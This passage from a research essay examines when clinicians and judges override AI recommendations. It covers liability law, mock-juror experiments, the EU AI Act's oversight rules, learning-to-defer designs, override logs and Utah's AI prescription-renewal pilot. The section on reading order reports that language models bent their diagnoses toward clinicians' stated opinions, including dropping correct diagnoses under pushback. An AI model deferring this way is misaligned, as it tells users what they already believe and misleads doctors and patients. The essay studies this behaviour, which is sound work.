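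That risk can distort her decisions even if she knows which choice is better for the patient. *Algorithmic Assistance with Recommendation-Dependent Preferences* (McLaughlin and Spiess, 2022) models a decision-maker who suffers an extra personal loss when she goes against a recommendation and is wrong. Suppose a missed cancer and an unnecessary operation are equally harmful, but blame makes a wrong override twice as bad for the radiologist as wrongly following the system. To minimise her own losses, she should override only if she is more than two-thirds sure that the system is wrong, rather than more than half.

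In the earlier example, she used old scans to override the system 60 times and was right 40 times, exactly two-thirds. If a wrong override had even slightly worse consequences for her, she would stop doing this, and the hospital's correct answers would fall from 920 to 900.

### How liability could remove the doctor

Froomkin and colleagues argued in 2019 that malpractice law could eventually make medicine less safe by encouraging hospitals to use better machines.

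Froomkin and colleagues begin their argument with the standard of care. Courts began to expect X-rays for suspected fractures soon after the technology appeared. Automated defibrillators became standard for first responders about a decade after the first articles on their clinical use. They expect diagnostic AI to spread easily, because a hospital can send its images to a remote system instead of buying an expensive machine. Once a system is demonstrably better than doctors, a hospital that relies on unaided doctors risks liability as well as harm to patients.

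At first, the hospital pays for both the system and the radiologists who check it. To save money, it then employs fewer radiologists and gives each more results to check, so the checks become more superficial. Froomkin and colleagues expect the radiologists' liability to stay the same. Eventually the radiologists rebel, the cost of insuring them reduces the savings, or the system becomes so reliable that hospitals and insurers remove them from the process. Cost could drive this change even without pressure from malpractice law.

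Removing the radiologists affects the data developers use to train later systems. Many diagnostic systems learn from images that panels of doctors have labelled. With few doctors left in the specialty, most new records would contain a machine's diagnosis instead. A sharper scanner would also require a new set of labelled images, and an old system could label them only if the same patients went through both scanners. Taking a second photograph of a mole is easy, but a second CT scan is harder to justify because it exposes the patient to more radiation.

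Errors would then become harder to detect. A surgeon who operates on a healthy patient soon discovers the mistake, but a missed tumour may go unnoticed for years. Retraining the machine on its own earlier diagnoses can also reinforce its mistakes if developers treat those diagnoses as correct. Froomkin and colleagues compare this with predictive policing, in which officers make more arrests in the neighbourhoods where a system sends them, and those arrests seem to confirm its predictions.

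Froomkin and colleagues consider the danger greater if machines also choose treatments. A system that always recommends a drug for a certain cancer produces no evidence about whether radiation would have worked better. They worry that such a system might stop improving and that nobody could be confident it hadn't got worse, though they don't claim that decline is inevitable.

### Requiring a doctor as well as a machine

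Froomkin and colleagues propose changing the standard of care so that it requires both using the machine and meaningful review by a doctor. If no doctor had properly reviewed the result, a hospital could not then defend itself by saying it had used the best machine available.

They also considered protecting doctors from liability for any override that was not grossly negligent, but feared that this would lead to too many overrides. Under their preferred rule, a doctor who overrode the system would still have to show that her decision was reasonable, but the patient could not win simply by showing that the doctor had overridden it.

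Froomkin and colleagues concede that their rule would be expensive and might put care out of some patients' reach. They also leave the courts to decide what counts as "meaningful" review. This is a large gap, because it is easier for a law to make a doctor sign off than to make her review the case carefully.

The rule would also produce the least new information when the system was most accurate. As Froomkin and colleagues point out, a doctor's review gives developers useful training data only if she corrects a mistake. The radiologist could correct at most 70 errors per 1,000 scans if the system was 90% accurate, but only seven if it was 99% accurate. When she wrongly overrode the system, she would add no useful data and would harm patients.

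Equitable Growth (2018), an American research organisation, objected briefly to a draft of the argument. It said that people define the categories used in diagnosis, and that human doctors later establish whether a diagnosis was right. It concluded that hospitals can't remove doctors from the process, and that serious problems arise only when machines recommend treatments they can't explain.

This is a good reply where someone independent of the system checks its answers. When a pathologist examines every spot a surgeon removes, developers can learn from the results even if no radiologist has read the scans. But nobody examines the spots surgeons leave in place, at least not straight away. Pathologists are also starting to use AI, so their check may not stay independent. The disagreement is smaller for treatment, where both sides see a more serious problem. Hospitals could address much of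 the concern about diagnosis by paying for independent checks on a sample of cases, without requiring a doctor to review every one.

### Does a better record create a duty to follow?

Berz, writing mainly about English law, argues that doctors currently have no general duty to follow AI recommendations, and that the law should not create one solely because a system performs better on average.

A system that outperforms the average doctor may not outperform the doctor being sued. Berz argues that a patient would need evidence that the system's advantage was decisive for this doctor and this patient to show that the doctor was negligent in not deferring to it. This requirement protects an outstanding liver specialist, but it fits awkwardly with the normal standard of care, under which courts usually compare a doctor with a competent colleague. A patient could reply that the system's advantage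 over that colleague is enough.

Berz is also concerned about patients who are underrepresented in the training data, such as members of racial minorities or people with rare diseases. A system could improve results on average while making more mistakes on these patients, and a general duty to follow it would expose them to those mistakes. This is a strong objection to a general duty, but a weaker one to a duty limited to patients for whom the developers have shown that the system works well.

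Berz would accept a duty to follow a system only if regulators have approved it and its use suits the patient. A body such as NICE, which assesses treatments for England's health service, must also have endorsed it, or doctors must generally accept it as reliable for that purpose. The doctor must also be able to understand, in clinical terms, why the system gave its answer. Once these conditions are met, a doctor may depart from the system but must justify doing so. The radiologist's old scan could justify a departure, but a vague feeling that the system was wrong probably would not.

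Berz therefore disagrees with Froomkin and colleagues more about a system that supplies only the label "cancer" than about a well-tested, officially recommended one that explains its diagnoses. Under Berz's conditions, the radiologist would have no duty to follow that label, even if the system was right in 79% of the cases where they disagreed. A patient whose cancer she left in place might find this hard to accept. Berz answers that professional responsibility depends on reasons a doctor can explain to others, and that a success rate does not supply a reason for the particular diagnosis.

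Berz also wants hospitals to keep records of what a system recommended and how the doctor weighed its advice. English courts can sometimes draw conclusions against a party that failed to keep evidence it should have kept. A hospital that deleted an opaque system's outputs might find it harder to defend itself, which would give hospitals a reason to record disagreements between doctors and the system.

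### What mock jurors hold against doctors

Legal scholars had also worried that malpractice law would stop doctors from following AI advice that departed from usual practice. *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?* (Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer, 2021) tested this with 2,000 American adults. Each read about a patient who was harmed after a doctor accepted or rejected an AI system's advice to give standard or nonstandard care.

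In *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*, Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment with 1,202 American adults, 1,358 German adults and 248 German physicians. They included physicians because German courts rely heavily on court-appointed medical experts. The case involved a dose of chemotherapy for ovarian cancer. Participants rated from 1 to 7 how strongly they agreed that other reasonably careful doctors could have made the same decision.

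| Dose the doctor gave | AI's advice | American adults | German adults | German physicians |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Same dose | 5.45 | 5.24 | 6.03 |
| Standard | Nonstandard dose | 5.03 | 4.94 | 5.79 |
| Nonstandard | Same dose | 5.16 | 4.80 | 6.07 |
| Nonstandard | Standard dose | 4.74 | 4.73 | 5.31 |

Among Americans, the AI's support raised the doctor's rating by 0.42 points whichever dose the doctor gave. The AI's support mattered even more to German physicians when the dose was nonstandard, raising their rating of the doctor by 0.76 points. It made no significant difference to how German adults judged a nonstandard dose. So following the AI was sometimes better for the doctor than rejecting it, and never clearly worse.

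But the average rating was above the midpoint in every group, even for doctors who gave a nonstandard dose against the AI's advice. The legal danger of overriding a system may be smaller than doctors fear. However, participants gave their ratings without hearing opposing experts or discussing the case with other jurors, so the ratings can't show how often a doctor would lose a lawsuit.

Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) describes an experiment in which mock jurors judged a radiologist who had missed an abnormality more harshly if an AI system had found it. When both the radiologist and the AI had missed a brain bleed, half of the participants sided with the patient. That share fell to a third when participants learned how often the AI's negative results were wrong. A radiologist's lawyer would therefore want jurors to know the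 system's error rate, though its developer might prefer to advertise only its successes.

The newest of these studies appeared in *Nature Health* in March 2026. An early version, *Radiologist-AI workflow can be modified to reduce the risk of medical malpractice*, lists 282 participants. They read about a case in which an AI system correctly flagged a CT scan as abnormal, but the radiologist missed the bleeding in the patient's brain. The radiologist either read the scan once, after the AI had flagged it, or read it both before and after seeing the AI's result, according to Penn State.

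Nearly 75% of participants found that the radiologist had failed in her duty of care when she read the images once, compared with 53% when she read them twice. The mistake and the injury were the same in both versions. Jurors seem to give a doctor credit for forming her own view, which gives her a legal reason to read the images before she sees the system's result.

It could also encourage her to do the second reading carelessly, since a record that says only that she read the scan twice may not show whether she studied it or glanced at it for two seconds. AJMC (2026) notes that the study can't predict real verdicts, and that nobody knows whether a second reading would help a doctor when the AI had missed the abnormality too.

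### How recommendations shield judges from blame

These experiments measure what jurors think, not whether professionals change their decisions to avoid blame. *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* (Albright, 2025) studied real decisions by bail judges in Kentucky. American judges rarely face lawsuits over their rulings, but voters and newspapers can blame them if someone they release commits a crime.

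In June 2011, a new Kentucky law recommended that judges release defendants without money bail if an algorithm rated their risk of missing court or being arrested again as low or moderate rather than high. Judges could already get these ratings before the law, and the way they were calculated did not change. A judge could still require money bail by giving a reason over the phone, even one as short as "flight risk."

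Albright models two ways such a recommendation could affect judges' decisions. If it only conveys the algorithm's prediction, it should not affect judges who already know the risk level. If it also shields them from blame when a release goes wrong, they should become more lenient towards the defendants it covers.

Albright used about 131,000 cases to compare changes in bail decisions for low-risk and moderate-risk defendants with changes for high-risk defendants, who received no recommendation. Lenient decisions rose by about 50% for the low-risk and moderate-risk defendants. But the law also required judges to consider the risk levels, which Albright estimates they had previously done in only about 80% of cases. After allowing for this, Albright found that the recommendation itself increased lenient decisions by 30% to 40% among defendants near the boundary between moderate and high risk.

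Albright also looked at people accused of minor offences who had none of the algorithm's risk factors. Judges would have little need for an algorithm to recognise that these people were low risk. The share of lenient decisions in this group still rose by about 15 percentage points, which is hard to explain if the recommendation influenced judges only by giving them information.

The study is strong evidence that recommendations can change decisions without changing what judges know about a defendant, but weaker evidence that fear of blame was the reason. The recommendation came from the state legislature, so some judges may have followed it because they thought elected lawmakers should decide how lenient bail ought to be. Others may have found it easier to accept the recommendation than to justify departing from it.

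Judges can face substantial pressure to follow a recommendation and still override it often. Only 32% of all defendants had received lenient bail before the change, so a rise of about half suggests that, even with the shield, judges still demanded money from roughly half of those covered by the recommendation. In the city that Angelova and colleagues studied, judges overrode 54% of recommendations to detain someone.

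### Laws that require human oversight

Lawmakers can also require a person to oversee the system. Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires developers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. An overseer must be able to understand the system's limits, stay aware of automation bias, interpret the system's output, disregard or reverse it, and stop the system. Another article requires organisations that use these systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

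Article 14 does not apply yet because an amendment has postponed the rules for high-risk systems, according to the European Parliament's guide *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026). The rules will apply from 2 December 2027 to a list of sensitive uses, including helping judges apply the law, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products such as medical devices. The liver system would probably fall under the later date.

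The EU delayed the requirements partly because the technical standards for meeting them are late. By October 2026, the European standards bodies had published only one, on quality management. The legal scholar Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, considers the changes mostly cosmetic and thinks the EU has only bought time.

*The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Ben Green, 2022) examined 41 such policies and argued that people are mostly unable to provide the oversight they require, because overseers often miss a system's mistakes and override its good advice. The policies can then do harm by making a faulty system seem safe, and an agency can answer complaints about the system by pointing out that a person makes the final decision.

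A human operator may take the blame when something goes wrong, despite having had little control over what happened. The anthropologist Madeleine Elish calls such a person a "moral crumple zone". A car's crumple zone protects the driver, but here the operator protects the technology and the organisations behind it.

One of Elish's examples is the 2009 crash of Air France Flight 447. The autopilot disconnected after ice blocked the plane's speed sensors, and pilots who were used to automation had to fly by hand in confusing conditions. They made serious mistakes, but Elish argues that blaming them draws attention away from how automation had shaped their job and skills.

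Froomkin and colleagues apply the term to doctors who have to check too many results. Suppose a hospital gives the radiologist 200 of the system's answers to sign in a shift. The hospital could say that a qualified person had overseen every diagnosis, and her signature would be on any report that turned out to be wrong. She would be legally responsible as if she had delegated a task to the system, although the workload the hospital set had made her relinquish the decision.

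The best defence of Article 14 is that it requires developers to make human oversight of AI possible, rather than simply assuming that it is. The Act also requires organisations to choose overseers with the necessary training and authority. A radiologist with 200 results to sign could use these rules to argue that the hospital was breaking the law, instead of only being able to complain about her workload.

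Human oversight can also be valuable even if it rarely improves borderline decisions. A radiologist who is no better than the system at classifying small spots can still notice that it has labelled a gallbladder as a tumour or processed the wrong patient's scan. She can find out whether a frail patient wants an operation, and patients who object to a decision have someone who must answer them. These benefits justify having a person who can stop the system, but they don't show that she should reconsider every diagnosis.

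Green would require an organisation to show, before using a system, that its proposed form of oversight works. For the liver system, which gets 900 of 1,000 spots right alone, the hospital would have to test what happens when its own radiologists review the results in the time it gives them. A rise to 920 would be evidence for letting them override the system's classifications. If the total fell to 800, the hospital would need to limit their review to malfunctions and patients' wishes, or find a better way to organise the review.

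## Ways of arranging work so that disagreement is useful

If radiologists make a hospital's results worse by overriding the AI system, the hospital can change who reads scans first, who settles disagreements, which scans a person reads at all, and what people learn afterwards. These changes are alternatives to banning overrides or tolerating them.

### Who answers first

If the radiologist answers before she sees the system's answer, any disagreement is recorded, but seeing the system's answer first might help her more. *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial of clinician-AI* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2026) tested both orders. Seventy American physicians worked through up to six written cases in an hour. A version of GPT-4 gave its own analysis, compared it with the physician's and criticised both.

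| | Average score |
|---|---|
| Physicians with ordinary reference sources | 75% |
| Physicians who answered first, then saw the AI's analysis | 82% |
| Physicians who saw the AI's analysis first | 85% |
| AI alone | 87% |

Physicians did better with the AI in either order than with ordinary sources, and the three-point gap between the two orders could easily be due to chance. The trial was only large enough to detect a gap of about ten points. But on the final diagnosis and next steps, physicians who saw the AI's analysis first did significantly better than the other AI group, by 8.9 points. Neither group's score differed significantly from that of the AI alone, which was based on only 30 responses.

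Goh and colleagues had used the same cases and found that access to GPT-4 barely helped. Everett and colleagues credit the improvement in their trial to the structured format. That seems plausible, but their physicians also had more experience with AI. Only 8% had never used a generative model, compared with 32% in the earlier trial. The same physicians scored 75% before seeing the AI's analysis and 82% afterwards, so the rise includes any gain they would have made from a second look without it.

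Letting the doctor go first also caused a problem in the trial. Physicians pasted their own answers into the system along with the case, and the model's analysis shifted towards those answers even though its instructions told it to disregard them. In a sample of 58 cases, the model's list included all three of the physician's diagnoses 48% of the time when the physician had answered first, and 3% of the time when the model had answered first.

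*Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations* (Lopez, Everett and colleagues, 2026) measured how clinicians' reasoning affects a model's diagnoses, using 61 published hospital cases and 21 configurations of eight models. The correct diagnosis appeared on the model's list 20.4 percentage points more often when the prompt included an expert's reasoning, but that reasoning already contained the diagnosis, so part of the gain is repetition. Plausible reasoning that missed the diagnosis made the correct answer appear 5.4 points less often on average, with drops ranging from almost nothing for Gemini 3 Pro to 29.8 points for GPT-4o.

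A system's agreement is much weaker evidence that the radiologist is right if the system has already seen her answer, and taking it as confirmation would make her overconfident. In the running example, she and the system disagree on 340 of 1,000 spots, and when they agree they are right 95% of the time. Suppose the system sees her reading first and adopts it in half the cases where they would have disagreed. They now agree on 830 spots but are right on only 665 of them, or 80%. The system's accuracy also falls, from 90% to 80%.

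Arguing with the model doesn't solve this. GPT-4o always gave up a wrong diagnosis when Lopez and colleagues argued for the correct one, but it also gave up a correct diagnosis 97% of the time when they argued for a plausible wrong one. The versions of GPT-5 that reason before answering gave up a correct diagnosis only 6% to 7% of the time, but they accepted a correction only 26% to 28% of the time. Newer models may strike a better balance.

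The finding complicates Lange's suggestion that a doctor with new evidence should give it to the system and ask again. If she types "it's a cyst, the 2021 scan shows the same spot" and the answer changes, she can't tell whether the scan or her opinion changed it. She should supply the scan and leave out her conclusion. If she has to give an opinion, admitting doubt helps. In three models that Lopez and colleagues tested, stating that the clinician was not confident recovered the lost diagnoses while keeping the benefit of expert input.

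In the simplest arrangement, the radiologist and the system answer separately, and the software shows neither answer until both exist. A liver system that receives only the image works this way already. This arrangement takes more of the radiologist's time, because she has to read every scan properly before she gets any help.

### Sending disagreements to another reader

Breast screening has long had a procedure for disagreements between people. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* describes the German version, in which two radiologists read each mammogram independently and a consensus conference or an arbitrator may settle the case.

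AI can join this procedure as a third reader. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* describes ScreenTrustCAD, a study by Dembrower and colleagues in which two radiologists read each mammogram without seeing the AI's result. If the AI's risk score for a scan exceeded a set threshold, the scan went to the consensus conference, where people decided what to do about it, even if neither radiologist had flagged it. Dembrower and colleagues found triple reading superior to conventional reading.

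The liver system is right in 79% of its disagreements with the radiologist, so a third reader who settles these disagreements is worth having only if they are right more often than that on the same cases. Another radiologist who looks at the same image and is right 70% of the time will usually make things worse. A third reader who orders an MRI scan and is right 85% of the time would correct a net 19 errors per 1,000 spots, but this would require 340 extra readings and scans. That is about 18 per error corrected, which might be justified for suspected cancer but not for a harmless cyst.

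For many tasks, people can combine a professional's answer with an AI's instead of choosing between them. Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues (*First, do NOHARM*, 2026) asked 101 American generalist physicians to write treatment plans for cases that doctors had referred to specialists. Access to AI improved the plans, but the physicians often left out the assistant's good suggestions and still scored below leading models working alone. If they had added all the assistant's recommendations to their own plans, the combined plans would have scored higher than either alone.

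That calculation was made after the fact, and a real patient might not want every test on both lists. Combining the lists works because most of the serious errors in the models' advice were omissions, and a plan can include both the doctor's blood test and the system's referral. The surgeon, however, has to choose between removing a spot and leaving it.

The extra reader can also be a machine. Wu and colleagues had one model review another's plan. The review helped when the final reviewer was a strong model, and more so when the models came from different companies. A second system is cheaper than a second doctor, but if both systems were trained on labels from the same radiologists, they may share the mistakes that a hospital most needs to find.

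### Dividing the cases

A hospital can decide in advance who takes which case, instead of having two readers on every case and resolving their conflicts. "Learning to defer" is a family of machine-learning methods that do this. For each case *x*, a rule estimates the expected loss if the system decides, *L*<sub>S</sub>(*x*), and if the human decides, *L*<sub>H</sub>(*x*). It sends the case to the human only if *L*<sub>H</sub>(*x*) + *c* < *L*<sub>S</sub>(*x*), where *c* is the cost of the human's time.

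Suppose the liver system struggles with fatty livers, which make up a fifth of the scans.

| | Spots | System right | Radiologist right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary livers | 800 | 760 | 540 |
| Fatty livers | 200 | 140 | 160 |
| All | 1,000 | 900 | 700 |

If the rule gives her the scans of fatty livers and leaves the rest to the system, the hospital gets 920 correct answers, as many as it got with the radiologist who overrode the system only when she had an old scan. At five minutes a scan, she spends 17 hours reading instead of 83.

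The rule compares losses because errors differ in harm. In fatty livers she is wrong 20% of the time and the system 30%. Suppose three-quarters of her errors are missed cancers and the rest are unnecessary operations, while all the system's errors are unnecessary operations. If a missed cancer is five times as bad as an unnecessary operation, her expected loss per spot is 0.15 × 5 + 0.05 = 0.8, and the system's is 0.3. The rule should then send fatty livers to the system, although she is right more often.

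Everett and colleagues describe a 2020 study by Wilder and colleagues of pathologists looking for breast cancer that had spread to lymph nodes. Wilder's team trained a model to be most accurate where the pathologists were weakest, and to learn when to consult them. Under this approach, the best system for a team may not be the one that scores best on its own.

To use such a rule, someone has to measure how well the human does on each kind of case, and the measurement goes out of date when she loses practice or the supplier updates the system. The rule also can't use information it isn't given. In the sepsis experiment, it could have sent on the patients with several failing organs, because their records showed the problem, but it can't identify a patient who should be sent on because of an old scan in another hospital's files.

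The largest test of dividing cases by AI score is the Swedish MASAI trial of breast screening. According to *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading*, the system scored each mammogram from 1 to 10. One radiologist read those scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10. In the comparison group, two radiologists read every mammogram without AI.

| | With AI | Two readers without AI |
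|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Cancers that appeared between screenings, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Share of cancers that screening caught | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Share of women without cancer whom screening cleared | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The first row comes from *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, which also reports a 44% reduction in reading work. The others come from the trial's final analysis, *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026), which covers almost 106,000 women. The row on cancers that appeared between screenings matters most, because a programme can inflate its detection rate by finding harmless growths. The difference in that row was not statistically significant, but the result met the trial's aim of showing that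 AI-supported screening was no worse.

MASAI is strong evidence that a score can safely be used to decide how much human attention a scan gets. It doesn't show that dividing the scans this way led to the extra cancers being found, because radiologists in the AI group also saw the system's output while reading. The trial also didn't let the system clear anyone alone. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading*, which uses Norwegian data, suggests why a human reader was worth keeping. The version of the software used in MASAI gave its top score to 87.1% of the cancers found at screening, so about one in eight fell in the group that would get a single reader. A newer version gave its top score to 93.5%. A hospital that installed the update without checking would have changed which women got two readers.

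### Systems that abstain

A system can also divide the work by declining to answer when it is unsure. This is easier to build than learning to defer because it needs no data on the human, but without that data the system can hand over cases that the human is even worse at. Suppose the liver system abstains on the 100 spots it finds hardest, where it would be right 60 times. If the radiologist is right on only 55 of them, abstaining leads to five more errors. She also gets the most difficult cases with no help, and if the system has handled everything else for years, she is out of practice.

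Withholding AI advice on some decisions may still change how people treat the advice they do receive. *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance* (Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which 455 people made eight personal finance decisions. The AI advised one group on every decision. For the other group, it withheld advice on two decisions, after telling participants that it would give advice only when doing so was likely to help. Both groups got advice on the last two decisions.

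Participants who rated themselves as financially expert took the advice 53% of the time if the AI had abstained earlier and 38% if it had not. Among the rest, abstention seemed to lower acceptance slightly, from 73% to 68%, though this could be chance. The gap among the self-rated experts arose because those who got constant advice had grown tired of it, not because a break had made the others more receptive to the AI.

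This would be useful if it held for doctors, who often reject good advice. But the participants were lay people, and the result depended on how expert they thought they were, not how accurate they were. The AI's advice was also always sound, so the experiment couldn't show whether abstention makes people accept bad advice too. In the two cases where the AI abstained for the other group, it advised the constant-advice group to switch to another option, even when their own choice was just as good, which could have annoyed them. Wolczynski and colleagues found no sign that the number of such disagreements explained the result. They favour mental burden as the explanation, but by their own estimate it accounts for about two of the 15 points.

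The study's system abstained at random to isolate people's reactions, so the 15-point effect did not come from better advice. A real system would abstain when it was likely to be wrong, and doctors might eventually notice that the answers it did give were more reliable.

### Making overrides harder

Deliberate friction means adding a step that slows people down so that they act less automatically. A common example is a box that a doctor must fill in before she can override the system.

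Whether this helps depends on which mistake her department tends to make. The junior ear doctors described earlier were right in only 17% of the cases where they rejected the system's answer, so a rule that discouraged half of their rejections would probably have helped. The same rule would have prevented good decisions by the better bail judges. For a radiologist who already signs whatever the system produces, the box makes it even easier to agree without thinking. Kentucky's bail law also required judges to give a reason only when they departed from the recommendation, though that requirement may have contributed little to the law's effect.

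A hospital that asks a radiologist for a reason when she overrides the AI can also ask for one when she drops her own first reading in favor of the AI's, so that both choices take similar effort. This adds little work, because she writes a reason only when she and the AI disagree. It also records the cases in which she was right but gave in.

The wording of the question matters more than the extra seconds. When asked "Why do you disagree?", she may write "looks benign", which only restates her disagreement. "What do you know that the system did not receive?" asks for private information, such as "scan from 2021", and lets her answer "nothing" if she has none. An honest "nothing" doesn't prove her wrong, but overrides made without private information usually fail.

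### Practice without the system, and a log of overrides

The evidence that AI erodes experts' skill is mixed, but a hospital that waits for clear evidence may have nobody left who can read a scan unaided. It can guard against this by hiding the AI's answer on a random tenth of scans until the radiologist has committed to her own.

Her unaided reading shouldn't stand as the final answer, or patients would be harmed by mistakes she makes while practising. If the software shows her the system's answer before the report goes out, the practice takes about eight hours of reading per 1,000 scans and doesn't reduce accuracy. Old scans with known outcomes are even better for practising on harmless spots, because she immediately learns whether she was right.

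The hidden-answer scans also measure her skill. If her accuracy on them falls from 70% to 60%, the hospital learns this years before an outage would reveal it.

A log does the same for overrides. Each entry needs her first reading, the system's answer, the final decision, her reason, and eventually the outcome. In the trial by Everett and colleagues, when physicians who had answered first then saw the AI's analysis, their scores for diagnosis and next steps rose in 52 cases, fell in 12 and stayed the same in 83. Almost no working doctor knows these numbers for her own decisions, and the physicians in the trial didn't learn theirs as they went along. After using the tool, at least 96% reported that its recommendations had made them more confident, presumably including some whose answers had got worse.

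A log takes time to become informative. If the radiologist overrides the system 20 times and is right 13 times, her true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from 43% to 82%, so nobody can tell whether she is helping. After 60 overrides with 40 right, the range narrows to between 54% and 77%, and she is probably doing some good. A small department might need years to judge one doctor. It can learn sooner by pooling all its doctors' overrides by reason and checking, for example, how often those based on an earlier scan were right.

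Missing outcomes are the larger difficulty. When a doctor overrides the AI and persuades a surgeon to leave a spot alone, the hospital needs a follow-up scan before it can count the override as right. Doctors may also override the AI less often if they expect a patient's lawyer to read the log, which is a reason to log every first reading and not only the overrides.

### Letting the system decide alone

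All these arrangements keep a person involved in the decision. A hospital could instead relinquish some decisions openly. The system would decide alone within a defined scope, and people would audit a sample of the results.

Utah has gone furthest towards this in 2026. Since January, residents have been able to ask an AI system made by the company Doctronic to renew certain prescriptions for $4. The state waived some rules for the pilot under a programme for testing new technology. The system can renew 192 drugs, according to *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026), for conditions such as high blood pressure, diabetes and depression. It can't write new prescriptions, change a treatment or handle controlled drugs under the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*.

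Nonalgorithmic's *Who renews your prescription?* (2026) describes two stages of review that Doctronic's system must pass before it works alone. The company's physicians review the first 250 requests in each group of medicines before anything goes to a pharmacy, and the next 1,000 afterwards. The system then calls a clinician only when its rules require one.

The results so far come mostly from the supervised stage. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that the system recommended renewal in 72% of cases over the first five months, and that the reviewing physicians agreed with 91% of those recommendations. Doctors were still reviewing every order in July, when *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* (Perrone, 2026) reported that the company expected to move to full automation soon. By the end of September the system had received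 2,317 requests and completed fewer than 600. In 13 of the renewals that doctors reviewed, both reviewing physicians disagreed with the system and raised a safety concern. The company puts agreement with doctors at 97% and reports no adverse events. Ten volunteer clinicians are now checking its figures for the state.

These numbers measure how often doctors would have made the same decision, which is not quite the same as whether patients were safe. The review thresholds are also too low to rule out rare but dangerous errors. If one renewal in 500 were dangerous, there would be a 61% chance of finding none in the first 250 requests and an 8% chance of finding none in all 1,250 reviewed. A system that renews prescriptions for a whole state could repeat such an error many times, so the audit has to continue after the system starts working alone.

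Utah's doctors object mainly that the system lacks information about patients. Some of the drugs require blood tests, and Nonalgorithmic cites an article in *JAMA Internal Medicine* by Jaiswal and colleagues, who found nothing in the public documents showing that the system can access laboratory results or doctors' notes. They observe that "rules cannot escalate on data the system does not see". As in the broken-leg example, a relevant fact may be missing from the system's data, but here nobody is there to notice it. The chair of the state's medical licensing board said that patients' circumstances have often changed when he sees them after six months. In March, 11 members of that board asked the state to halt the programme. In a May memo, the state's AI policy office weighed whether to require access to patients' health records, and compared the system's information with what human prescribers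 routinely have. That is the right comparison, since a busy doctor may also renew a prescription without opening the file.

Calling the system "autonomous" doesn't make clear who is responsible for a bad prescription renewal. Jaiswal and colleagues count five parties who might be, including the developer, the pharmacy and the patient who accepted the terms of service. Those terms cap damages and require arbitration, but the company carries malpractice insurance and the state's agreement preserves patients' legal remedies.

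In October, Utah allowed an AI system to issue first prescriptions for acne, but a doctor must review every case (KLIF, *Can AI Prescribe Medicine?*, 2026). Outside evaluators will take part in the latest round of pilots (Stevens, *Utah launches health care AI push with new clinical pilots, outside evaluators*, 2026). The state seems to be relinquishing decisions one kind at a time, starting with those in which a doctor has already made the main choice.

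Breast cancer screening by AI alone has been modelled but is not yet practised. *Cost Effectiveness Analysis of an AI-Assisted Breast Cancer Screening Programme in Singapore* estimated that AI reading mammograms alone would miss the fewest cancers, 85 compared with 144, and produce the greatest gain in health. But it would also cost more and raise 4,097 false alarms, substantially more than the alternative. In the model, AI-assisted reading was the best value, though a different cut-off between suspicious and normal mammograms could change the ranking.

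### A signature that changes nothing

Although open relinquishment sounds reckless next to a rule that a doctor signs every report, it is fairer to compare it with what the doctor actually does under that rule. If the liver radiologist signs all 1,000 of the system's answers without changing any, the hospital gets 900 right, the same number as it would without her.

Suppose each signature takes a minute. Instead of giving 1,000 automatic signatures, which would reveal nothing about the system's accuracy, the hospital could use the same time to have its radiologists read 200 randomly chosen scans carefully. It would check those scans against laboratory results or follow-up scans, because a reader who is right 70% of the time can't grade a system that is right 90% of the time. At 90% accuracy, the audit should find about 20 errors. If the hospital investigates whenever it finds 30 or more,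 it will raise a false alarm about 2% of the time and detect a drop to 80% accuracy about 97% of the time.

The audit would also keep the radiologists in practice, and the hospital would have to answer for its own rule instead of leaving the blame with whoever signed. Wu and colleagues expect health systems to move toward having clinicians audit AI anyway, because there are too many outputs to review each one.

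An audit finds errors too late for the patients in the sample, though, and nobody conducting one asks a frail patient whether she wants an operation. If the radiologist does more than sign, and uses old scans to raise the total to 920 correct answers per 1,000, letting the system decide alone gives 20 fewer correct answers. A hospital with a good log can tell whether its radiologists are improving on the system's answers. It could relinquish the kinds of case where years of overrides have brought no improvement, keep the others, and still have someone on duty who can stop the system when it labels a gallbladder as a tumour.

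### One clinic's procedure

Suppose a liver clinic combines several of these arrangements. A patient's scan shows a spot. Nobody is waiting in an operating theatre, so the clinic has days rather than minutes to respond.

The radiologist reads the scan without seeing the system's answer and records "cyst, fairly sure". The system receives the image but not her reading, and its answer is "cancer", with a probability of 70%. The software then shows her both answers. She first checks for a malfunction and finds that the system has outlined the right spot in the right patient.

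Next she has to say what she knows that the system did not receive. If she has an earlier scan showing the same spot at the same size, she adds it to the system's input, without her opinion, and runs the system again. If the answer is still "cancer", or the system can't use old scans, she may override the answer and select "earlier scan" as her reason. The patient then gets a follow-up scan in three months instead of an operation.

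Today the radiologist has no earlier scan, only a smooth outline that the system could also detect. Under the clinic's rule, the system's answer stands as the working diagnosis, so the patient needs further tests. He has an MRI scan, which a second radiologist reads without knowing who gave which answer. The scan shows a cyst, and the surgeon and patient agree to leave it alone and scan it again in six months.

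The clinic logs the case as unresolved instead of counting the radiologist's first reading as right, and a clerk books the follow-up scan. Six months later the spot has not grown, so the clinic records that she was right and the system was wrong.

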